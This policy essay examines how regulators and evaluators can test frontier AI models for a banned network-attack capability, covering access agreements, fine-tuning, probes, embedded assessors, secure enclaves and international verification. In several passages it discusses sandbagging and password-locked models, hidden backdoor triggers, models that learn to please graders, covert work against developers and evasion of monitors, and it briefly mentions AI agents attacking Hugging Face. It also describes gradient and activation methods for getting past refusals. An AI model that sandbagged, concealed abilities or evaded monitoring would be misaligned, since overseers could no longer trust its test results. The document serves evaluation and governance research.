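These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 yet. It would not be surprising if it hasn't after only a few months, because it can first request information and hold a structured dialogue with the provider before asking for access to the model.

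The power also has two weaknesses compared with a voluntary agreement. First, it doesn't establish a test before release, so an investigation could begin when a model has been on sale for months, and a customer could already have used it for an attack. Second, the Act mainly covers models that providers put on the EU market, so the power may not apply to a developer that keeps a model inside the company or offers it only in the US. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, so the Commission might get round this second limit by requesting access to Fable 5.1, if Anthropic offers it in the EU.

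The Commission would need to ask specifically for access without the filters. A standard API key would give it only the access that it could have bought without using its legal power.

### Which gaps does an agreement close?

The table assumes a fairly good voluntary agreement, under which a government body gets access before release to a version of the model without safeguards, but not to its weights.

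| Gap in ordinary API testing | What the agreement does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards hide the model's ability | Mostly closes it | Some trained refusals may survive, and the developer may not supply an unprotected version every time |
| The tester doesn't know which version is answering | Narrows it | The developer picks the snapshot, identifies it and may change the model before release |
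| The tester doesn't get the model's best performance | Narrows it | A week may be too short to build a good harness or try fine-tuning |
| The developer or the model is concealing an ability | Leaves it largely open | The developer knows that a test is coming, and replies alone can't rule out sandbagging |
| Some models never reach customers | Narrows it | The tester sees only the unreleased models that the developer offers |

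An access agreement improves most on API testing when the developer is honest and safeguards are the main obstacle to testing. If the developer supplies the right snapshot with its filters off, testers can attribute failed attacks to the model rather than to the filters.

An agreement may make it easier for a dishonest developer to give testers a weaker model without affecting its customers, because the developer knows who the testers are, when they will start and which connection they will use. The companies that GAO tested didn't know they were being tested.

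A government can recover some of this surprise by secretly testing the public service after release and comparing the results with those from before release. Suppose the supplied snapshot failed the network attack in every run, but the public service, with its safeguards on, later completed it. The ability might have come from a later update or better elicitation. If the procedure that succeeded on the public service still failed in every run on the original snapshot, the developer would have to explain the difference. This comparison can't expose a model that the developer keeps entirely to itself.

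Fine-tuning at AL2 would help against sandbagging by the model, but not against a developer that had supplied a different model. Making the agreement compulsory would solve that problem only if the law also gave the government a way to check which models the developer held.

### The case for voluntary access

A large practical advantage of voluntary agreements is that they already exist. CAISI had completed its 40 evaluations by May 2026, three months before the Commission could enforce its power under Article 92. Developers have handed over unreleased models, versions without safeguards and details of their filters. A company that feared legal penalties might supply only what its lawyers thought it had to and dispute any other requests.

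Developers also have reasons to cooperate. Government testers can find a flaw before criminals do, and a good result may reassure customers. The agreements can also be changed quickly, whereas a legislature may need years to amend a law that specifies the wrong kind of access.

These agreements work best when both sides want the same thing, such as a stronger filter. A ban on a capability gives them conflicting interests, because a successful attack in the test could stop the developer from selling, or even keeping, a model that cost a great deal to train. Facing that risk, the developer could withdraw from the agreement, supply an early snapshot of the model or allow only a few days of testing. A long record of cooperation under the current agreements is weak evidence of how a company would behave once a bad result could have those consequences.

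A government could remove some of the developer's discretion without a new testing law. The agreement could let the testers choose among all recent snapshots and require the developer to state in writing which one it released and to allow another test if it trained the model further. This would still depend on the developer's word, but a false written statement would give prosecutors or regulators something definite to investigate, unlike a vague understanding that CAISI will see "the model".

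The secrecy of the results is a separate problem. A confidential finding can help the developer fix a fault and the government protect its networks, but it cannot reassure another country, and a regulator may not be able to use it against the company if the agreement limits how the government can use the information. Order 14409 provides for confidentiality, nondisclosure and restrictions on use. Without revealing an attack method, the government could publish the test date, the model snapshot, the state of the safeguards, the amount of effort and whether the model crossed the threshold. Outsiders could then distinguish a week of queries from a month with a helpful-only version.

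Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues more broadly in La Nación that the administration's emphasis on national security favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He says decisions with such large consequences need a public explanation. His objection is weaker for a narrow question such as whether a model can attack a network, where security agencies have most of the expertise, but stronger when the same officials decide whether the public may use the model.

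The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's double role in helping to set the standard for a covered frontier model and then deciding whether a model meets it. No qualified outsider can catch a mistake. If the benchmark uses a poor harness, for example, a model that can attack networks may score below the threshold, and the NSA may never learn of the error. The agency also breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its intelligence work, so it may want to use some of the models it assesses.

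The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They have secure facilities and cleared staff, and restrictions on their other work keep them from depending on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because outsiders can't currently tell why one company gets early access and another doesn't.

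These centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government, which pays them. Government funding matters less for catching technical errors than for resisting political pressure. A second team with its own harness could still find that the NSA's test had underestimated a model. But if the White House wanted a particular answer, a centre that relied on defence contracts might not be much harder to influence than CAISI.

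The six developers that signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks in La Nación what role that leaves for government testing. One answer is that government testers don't depend on the developer for money, whereas a hired auditor can lose the contract. But under the current US agreements, the developer still controls government testers' access to the model and can withdraw it.

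## What does access deeper than queries add?

Government testers with early access mostly send requests and read replies, even when the filters are off. Deeper access would let them train the model further, study its internal activity or read the developer's records of how it was made. Such access is riskier for the developer, so a regulator should be able to explain what it would add to a test of the simulated network attack.

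### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. They compare a query-only audit to judging software without reading or changing its source code. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and those guesses bias the result. A developer who knows the questions can also correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.

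Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. It keeps the developer's technology private, costs less than the alternatives, and lets auditors use the same audit on differently built systems. They also consider the evidence more conclusive. If a model completes the network attack, the result is direct evidence about that model, whereas a training set full of hacking exercises doesn't show that the model learned from them.

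Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not always sufficient. They say it can't reveal, for example, a developer's intentions or whether the developer's practices are good, and they would often add other information, such as word probabilities. The two groups disagree mainly about how much more to ask for. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need full access, because audits of many systems can't be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues want the depth of access to increase with the level of scrutiny.

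How much deeper access adds depends on the kind of rule being tested. Cen and Alur's case study is a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. An auditor can learn a lot about bias by comparing a tool's outputs for different groups of applicants. But a ban on a capability also covers what a model could do under conditions nobody has tried.

For such a ban, deeper access is most useful for finding a case where the model succeeds, and black-box access is often enough to prove that it does. For example, a tester might use the model's internals to find an unusual prompt that leads it to complete the attack. The tester can then send that prompt to the unmodified model and record the success, which meets Cen and Alur's standard of evidence.

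Cen and Alur also suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the evidence must be strong enough to overturn a starting presumption. If the law presumes that a model complies, a regulator needs one well-checked success to overturn that presumption, which API testing can sometimes provide. If the law presumes that a large new model has the capability until the developer shows otherwise, failed queries will not be enough, and the developer would have to offer evidence beyond queries.

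Later experiments support Casper and colleagues' case for fine-tuning access more than their case for looking inside the model. In the UK auditing games, the blue team could study the models' internal activity from the start but still misjudged four of the five models before fine-tuning, though better tools might improve that result.

### Fine-tuning, internal activity and training records

Evaluators have wanted fine-tuning access for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an account of early tests of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to that account, ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning to reliably judge the model's risky capabilities.

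Fine-tuning can bring out a hidden ability, but the tester then has to decide whether the training revealed the ability or added it. One check is to give the same training to a model known to be weaker. If the weaker model completes the network attack too, the training probably taught both models how to do it. If only the suspect model succeeds, it probably already had most of the ability.

Access to internal activity makes some searches much faster. Suppose a tester wants to change one word in a 20-word prompt so that the model stops refusing. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are about two million possible changes. A tester who can only send queries has to try them one by one or guess. Gradients give a rough ranking of all two million in a single calculation, so the tester can try the most promising ones first. Casper and colleagues also describe attacks that change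 the model's activations directly instead of through a prompt.

These methods are good at getting past refusals, but they don't make the model more skilled. A model that agrees to attack the network may still fail at the fourth step. If it succeeds only while a tester is altering its activations, lawmakers would have to decide whether that counts as having the capability, since no user of the service could alter them.

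A tester can also train a probe to estimate what information the model's activations contain. For example, a probe might indicate that the activations identify which server holds the protected file, even though none of the model's commands involve that server. This would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't show that the model could break in.

Training records help a tester decide what to look for and where. A log might show that the developer trained the model on thousands of break-in exercises, and a list of saved snapshots might include one that the developer never mentioned. Even a complete copy of the weights would not include these records. For a rule that covers every model a developer holds, records may be the most important kind of access, because a tester cannot learn from one model's weights whether another model exists. But records are also the easiest evidence to falsify or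 leave incomplete.

### How many samples would a probe need?

Srivastava's theorems describe a model with a hidden switch. The paper also has a hopeful result for a tester who can use a probe on the model's internals to estimate whether an input has turned the switch on.

He measures the probe's quality, γ, by adding the share of triggers it catches to the share of ordinary inputs it correctly clears, and subtracting 1. A probe that guesses at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. One that is right 90% of the time on each kind of input scores 0.8.

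To estimate the average harm in deployment to within an error *e*, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, he gives the sample size

*m* ≥ 18 / (γ² × *e*²) × ln(12/η).

With γ = 0.8, *e* = 0.05 and η = 0.05, the fraction is 18 / (0.64 × 0.0025), or 11,250. The logarithm of 240 is about 5.48, so the theorem requires about 61,700 deployment inputs and the same number of test inputs, or about 123,000 in total. Halving the permitted error would quadruple these numbers.

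The black-box tester failed because triggers were rare in the test, but the formula doesn't depend on how rare they are. It does assume that the tester has a working probe and knows its accuracy. People normally build and check a probe with labelled examples, and a tester who already had examples of the hidden triggers could send them to the model instead of using a probe.

The proof also corrects wrongly for the probe's mistakes, which is a more serious problem than its abandoned calculation. Suppose one input in five is a trigger, in both testing and deployment, and only triggers cause harm, so the true risk is 20%. If the probe is 90% accurate on both triggers and other inputs, Srivastava's method would estimate the risk at about 11%, even with unlimited samples. The 61,700 figure is therefore not a dependable guarantee.

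Much of the advantage comes from having real deployment inputs. A tester without a probe could reach the same accuracy by running the model on a random sample of only about 740 of these inputs, scoring the harm in each reply, and averaging the scores. Both methods estimate average harm but don't establish whether the model can attack a network.

### Why the final snapshot may be too late

Most outside tests happen shortly before release. Some evaluators argue that these tests miss behaviour that appears during training or while the company uses the model internally, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

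*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from a project between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, sets out a plan to examine models throughout training, testing and internal use. Apollo argues that a model can do damage inside the company before anyone outside has seen it, so a test just before release comes after the first period of risk. It also argues that training can change a model in ways that make the final version harder to judge. Apollo cites its earlier work with OpenAI, which found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what users ask for. By the end of training, such a model may be very good at giving testers the answers they want.

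Apollo is concerned with behaviour, but the timing argument applies at least as strongly to a ban on possessing a capability. If a snapshot can complete the network attack in March and the developer releases a later version in September, the breach began six months before release. Testing the released version might reveal the capability, but it couldn't show how long the developer had had it.

Testing training snapshots costs more, though perhaps not prohibitively. At UK AISI's average price for its cyber tasks, 300 runs on each of ten snapshots would cost about $30,000. The tester would still have to examine the final version thoroughly, because an ability can appear late in training.

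### METR inside Anthropic

An outsider usually has to work inside the company to see earlier snapshots and training records. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators this kind of access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic shared unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. Such access is useful for checking a developer's argument, but the developer still supplies most of the evidence.

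Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It would rather let outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The restriction on architecture could matter for a technical test, because activations are hard to interpret without knowing how the parts of the model fit together.

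Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
- In the third, they get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second tier.

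METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report under the first tier. A reader who learned only that both were "independent evaluators" of Anthropic could easily overestimate what SecureBio is free to publish.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, assessors can use snapshots, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four organisations have quite different assignments:

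| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and snapshots, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the models' internals | Its own tools for interpreting models | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
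| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, separately, whether OpenAI's monitors catch misbehaviour | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training are good enough | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | No published results about internal-only models |

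METR seems to have the most freedom within its assignment. According to OpenAI's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can set its own priorities for the selected run and design its own elicitation experiments.

Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI behaviour. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Starting in early December, Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and it will report what it asked for and what it got. Transluce accepts no payment for the work, and both organisations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

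The four assignments mostly concern what models tend to do and whether OpenAI would notice. None is to test whether a model can carry out a network attack, so good reports from all four assessors would not mean that anyone had tested for the prohibited capability. The access would still be valuable for enforcing a capability ban, since it includes unreleased models and snapshots that an API customer can't reach.

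### Disputes over scope and publication

The pilots drew criticism as soon as OpenAI announced them. Mowshowitz considers the assessors well chosen and the work worthwhile. He thinks OpenAI may well be meeting its commitments under the White House accord, but argues that it is not meeting Altman's stronger pledge.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessors' staff, chooses which employees they can speak to, and sets different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but several of the restrictions the article criticises also appear in the assessors' announcements. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, who work under an agreement with the company that sets the scope, from third-party auditors, such as regulators, who do not work for the company. OpenAI's assessors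 are closer to external auditors, even when they aren't paid.

Access to staff is a particular problem. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

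The messages may not matter much for testing one known model, since the tester can run the network attack without them. They matter far more for finding out which models exist, because an engineer might mention an unlisted model in passing. That could be more useful to a regulator than another thousand test runs on a model already known.

The companies and evaluators have also argued over what the evaluators can publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over this, Reuters reported in October, because they feared losing trade secrets. One difficulty is that the same details can be both a trade secret and the evidence for a finding. The resulting terms differ:

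- Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what they cover.
- OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
- Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
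- Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce's restriction would be the most damaging in a test for a prohibited capability. An evaluator could discover that an internal model completes the network attack but be unable to tell the public. The committee would know, but it belongs to the foundation's board and is not a regulator. A law could solve this by requiring evaluators to report a suspected breach to the authorities whatever their contract says.

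*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a flaw that criminals could use, but makes less sense for a finding that a model has a forbidden ability, since a better filter would not bring that model into compliance.

Even generous access is of limited use without enough time and people. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days investigating on site at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Apollo's six people have four months, which should allow a more careful reading,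 but they still can't read everything a large AI company produces.

### Checking a model without receiving its weights

Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", a compromise for developers worried about theft of the weights. The tester sends programs to the developer's machines, which run them on the model and return the results. In their comparison, the tester can carry out every attack, fine-tuning experiment and study of internal activity that white-box access allows, and loses only the ability to copy the weights.

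The developer still has to prevent a dishonest tester from smuggling the weights out in the results. If the model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, and the developer limits the results to one gigabyte a day, a complete copy would take 1,000 days. The limit would hardly affect a tester who needs only text, but it could hamper one who needs to save large numbers of activations.

This arrangement protects the developer better than it protects the tester, who has to trust that the machines really ran the requested program on the right model. Secure enclaves can reduce that problem. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer's hardware, designed so that even the operator of the machine can't read or change what is inside. A test could work like this:

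1. The developer gives the regulator a fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight produces a different code.
2. Both sides inspect and approve the program that will run the test.
3. The developer loads the encrypted weights into the enclave, and the regulator loads the encrypted test tasks.
4. The chip signs a statement that identifies the program, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The program adds the fingerprint of the weights it used. This signed evidence is called hardware attestation.
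5. The enclave releases only the results that both sides agreed to release.

The regulator never gets the weights, and the developer can't train a model to fail the tasks because it never sees them. This arrangement would suit a classified benchmark like the NSA's. For the network attack, the simulated network would also have to be hidden from the developer, either inside the enclave or on the regulator's own machines with an encrypted connection.

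Attestation could also show which model customers are using. If the public service ran in enclaves too, it could attach a signed fingerprint to its replies, and anyone could compare that with the tested model's fingerprint. The fingerprint would not match if the model had been compressed or given even a small, harmless update, so developers would have to register new fingerprints often. If the regulator wanted to know about the whole service, the attestation would also need to cover the filters and the system prompt.

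The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip. The manufacturer could make a mistake or leak its keys, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. A developer that keeps the hardware in its own building would have plenty of time to try to do the same.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this reliance on the chip. They prove mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing anything about the secret numbers in it. The developer first commits to a set of weights by publishing a code that it can't later match to different weights. It can then prove that a particular reply came from running those weights on a particular request. The regulator can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

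The disadvantage is that producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the reply. Proving every step of an attack that uses up to 100 million tokens looks impractical for the largest models. After the test, a regulator could instead ask for proofs of randomly chosen replies. If the developer had used a weaker model for 10% of the replies, 30 random checks would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the developer had swapped the model for only one crucial reply, the checks would probably miss it.

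Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can establish which weights ran, on which inputs, and with what result, but they can't turn a failed test into proof that an ability is absent. If a model fails the network attack 300 times in an enclave, the regulator can be more confident that the failures are genuine outputs of that model. The harness may still have been poor, or the model may have been sandbagging, since a password-locked model's wrong answers would also come with valid proofs.

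The regulator could also fine-tune the model inside the enclave before running the attack. A failure would then be better evidence, because the regulator would know that this particular model still failed after a specified amount of training. Neither the enclave nor the fine-tuning would expose a developer that had registered a weaker model's fingerprint and kept a stronger model on other machines. To find the stronger model, the regulator would need records of those machines' activity or an employee willing to talk.

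## What can a government learn about another country's closed model?

Enclaves, training records and interviews with engineers require the developer's consent or a law that binds the developer. A government worried about a foreign model may have neither, so it may be limited to the access it can buy.

Some governments can reach a given model much more easily than others. A regulator in London can open an ordinary account and query GPT-6 Astra, but one in Beijing can't because OpenAI doesn't sell access in China.

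### A model sold worldwide

A regulator that can open an account with a foreign company is in much the same position as GAO's investigators were. It could prove that the service completes the network attack. Failed attempts would support only a limited claim that the service does not complete it. They would be weak evidence about the model behind the service and almost no evidence about the developer's other models.

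The regulator also faces problems that GAO did not. If a foreign ministry goes through OpenAI's identity checks, the company learns who is testing and could then watch the account, tighten its filters or answer with another model. Hundreds of long runs may also look like an attempt to copy the model, which developers try to block.

A covert account avoids this, but AI companies' terms commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards without permission. A rival government could also see a covert test as spying, and the tester might have to reveal its accounts to prove what it found.

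Testing through both the ministry's own account and a covert one can reveal special treatment. Suppose an attack fails all ten times through the ministry's account but succeeds four times out of ten through the covert one. If the true success rates were equal, all four successes would come from the covert account only about 4% of the time. The company might have an innocent explanation, such as different filters for different customers, but the ministry would have good reason to ask for one.

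### A model sold only at home

In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from mainland China and other places it does not serve. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China. A Chinese state institute therefore couldn't qualify for access by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

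Chinese developers such as Z.ai and DeepSeek sell API access to foreigners. Services meant for users inside China can be harder to reach because many require a mainland phone number, which Chinese rules tie to its owner's identity.

A government blocked from using the model could ask someone in the developer's country to open an account, at some legal risk to that person. It could also use a reseller, but resellers sometimes substitute other models. A successful attack through a reseller would therefore prove only that some model has the prohibited capability, and the accused developer could reply that the model wasn't its own.

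Even the claim that the service completes the attack would require evidence of which service answered. A two-sample test would need replies from a genuine account for comparison, which the tester lacks. Failures through a reseller are very weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, since they could come from a cheaper model.

### A state programme with no outside service

A defence ministry might train a model and let only its own staff use it. There would then be no service open to outsiders to make claims about, and a foreign tester would have no way to test claims about the model or about everything else the ministry holds.

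The evidence has to come from something other than testing. For example, investigators might find that an intruder moved through a company's network faster than a person could type. That would suggest that an AI model was involved, but the ministry's hackers could have chosen the target, corrected the model's mistakes or supplied a missing step. The investigators would therefore struggle to show that the model had worked unaided, which is what the hypothetical rule forbids.

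### How CAISI tests Chinese models

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models, and most of them avoid these problems because the developers had released the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method most clearly. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of querying the APIs of Z.ai or DeepSeek. It warned that tests through those APIs might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. CAISI didn't explain the choice, but one advantage is that Z.ai never saw the test tasks, some of which are private.

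CAISI also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, on rented cloud hardware, for an evaluation published in May (CAISI, 2026). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the weights ran locally in CAISI's 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refers readers to the DeepSeek report for its methods and does not separately state where CAISI ran the model.

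If these models had been closed, CAISI would have lost several things:

- **Knowing what it tested.** CAISI chose a compressed version of GLM-5.2, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor its own set-up had damaged the results.
- **Separating the model from the service.** The DeepSeek models avoided some political topics. As TechRepublic points out, the weights ran locally, so the censorship appeared to be part of the model and not a filter on DeepSeek's service.
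- **Results that others can check.** Z.ai or a third country could download the same weights and repeat the tests. They could also try harder. CAISI limited each attempt at writing an exploit to 300 messages, and anyone with the hardware could raise that limit.

Closed weights would also have distorted the comparison between countries. CAISI could test leading American models with their filters off because the developers cooperated. It would probably have had to test a closed Chinese model with the filters on. The American models would then have looked further ahead than they were, and a government relying on the comparison would have underestimated its rival.

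Although CAISI had the weights, its results are only lower bounds on what the models can do. CAISI left the trained refusals in place on every model. GLM-5.2 never refused the exploit tasks, so refusals probably didn't lower its scores on them, but fine-tuning might have raised those scores.

### The test of Kimi K3

CAISI came closest to testing a closed Chinese model in July 2026, when it and UK AISI examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

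The institutes ran only selected cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They did not say whether they used Moonshot's API. Their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability came from a single set of 41 exploit tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models.

On those tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. But Kimi K3 did complete one run in ten of The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step network attack. If the hosting arrangements had ruled out that test too, the assessment would have included no completed attack, and readers might have concluded that the model couldn't carry one out.

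The institutes did only ten runs, so they could also easily have missed a success this rare. UK AISI and CAISI note that the simulated network has no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attack, so the result applies to small, poorly defended networks where the attacker already has a foothold.

Once the weights of a model like Kimi K3 are public, any state with enough hardware has at least that model's abilities. A foreign government can therefore use downloadable models to work out the minimum a secret programme could do, even without knowing whether the programme exists.

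### Letting the host country do the testing

Two governments could agree that each will test its own developers' models and share the results. The host country's institute may be able to get a version without safeguards, and it can require more from a domestic company than a foreign regulator can. But the host may want the tests to find no prohibited capability.

A clean result is more informative if the institute rarely clears capable models. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out the attack, and that the institute always clears an incapable model. If the institute would also clear a capable model 90% of the time, through weak methods or dishonesty, a clean result lowers the government's estimate only to about 47%. If that rate were 20%, the estimate would fall to about 17%.

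Agreed methods can reduce errors from weak testing. Both institutes could first try their procedure on the same downloadable model that is known to succeed. Kimi K3 would be a demanding choice because it seems to succeed only occasionally, so each institute might need about 30 runs. This checks an institute's competence but not its honesty, since the institute could test Kimi K3 well and then deliberately test its own country's secret model badly.

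The choice of tasks also affects how capable a model appears. On tests that DeepSeek selected and reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On tests that CAISI had committed to in advance, some of them private, it was closer to a model released eight months earlier. DeepSeek presumably wanted its model to look strong, whereas a country hiding a banned ability would prefer tests that make its model look weak. Each government should therefore contribute some tasks that the other doesn't see beforehand, though the most realistic tasks may reveal software flaws that a government wants to keep secret.

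Governments already cooperate on methods. NIST has announced a list of key practices and open questions from an international network of AI measurement institutes. But it is harder to agree on methods with a rival than with an ally, and China was not among the network's founding members.

### Testing each other's models

Under a reciprocal agreement, each government would send testers to the other's developers, perhaps using enclaves so that neither side could copy the weights. A tester who watched the runs could make a much better case that a particular model lacks the prohibited capability, but could not prove it. Each government would also have some leverage, because it could stop admitting the other's testers if its own were obstructed.

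The exchange might not be equal, though, because the country with the better models would give away more. Visiting testers would learn how good the other country's best model is, and the logs of a successful attack could help them carry out real attacks. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

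Visiting testers would also still see only the models that the host admits to having, unless they could check the list by other means.

### Inspections, informants and computing power

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways to check for undeclared training runs and data centres. Methods that need little or no help from the suspected country include satellite images, energy monitoring, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Others, such as inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, need its permission. The rest depend on rules for the chips, which could report their location or what they are doing.

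These methods are better at finding activity than at measuring ability. An inspector may discover that a ministry trained a large model without declaring it, but would still have to run the model to find out whether it can attack a network. An agreement that limits training runs is therefore easier to check than one that bans a capability. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that states may refuse an agreement whose terms they can't check, so lawmakers have a practical reason to consider limiting training runs.

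Monitoring might detect the data centre used to train a large model. California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations per second, a training run of that size takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the data centre would draw roughly 40 megawatts. A government would find it hard to hide such a building completely, but it might disguise the building's purpose.

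But a ministry could start from a downloaded model and fine-tune it on network attacks. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. For this run, 1% would be about 290 chips drawing 0.4 megawatts, which could fit in an ordinary server room. Running the finished model might take only a few machines. Monitoring computing power is therefore much more useful against a country that trains a new frontier model than against one that adapts an existing model.

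*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. It considers rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, so the fine-tuning example is too small to be covered. Many of the devices still have to be built and tested against people trying to defeat them.

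A whistleblower could reveal what this equipment would not detect, such as a small team adapting a model in a server room. In a state programme, few people may know the secret, and those who reveal it may face prison. A whistleblower's claims also need checking. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US relied on an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. An informant who named a model, a building and a date would be more useful than one who said only that the ability exists, because inspectors could check those details.

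### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China have not announced any agreement to test each other's models. After a summit in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and don't mention testing.

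The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. This was an American expectation, not an agreed text. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 instead expected talks on how to classify risks, when to report incidents and how to involve more countries.

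The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dates the next round of the dialogue to 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

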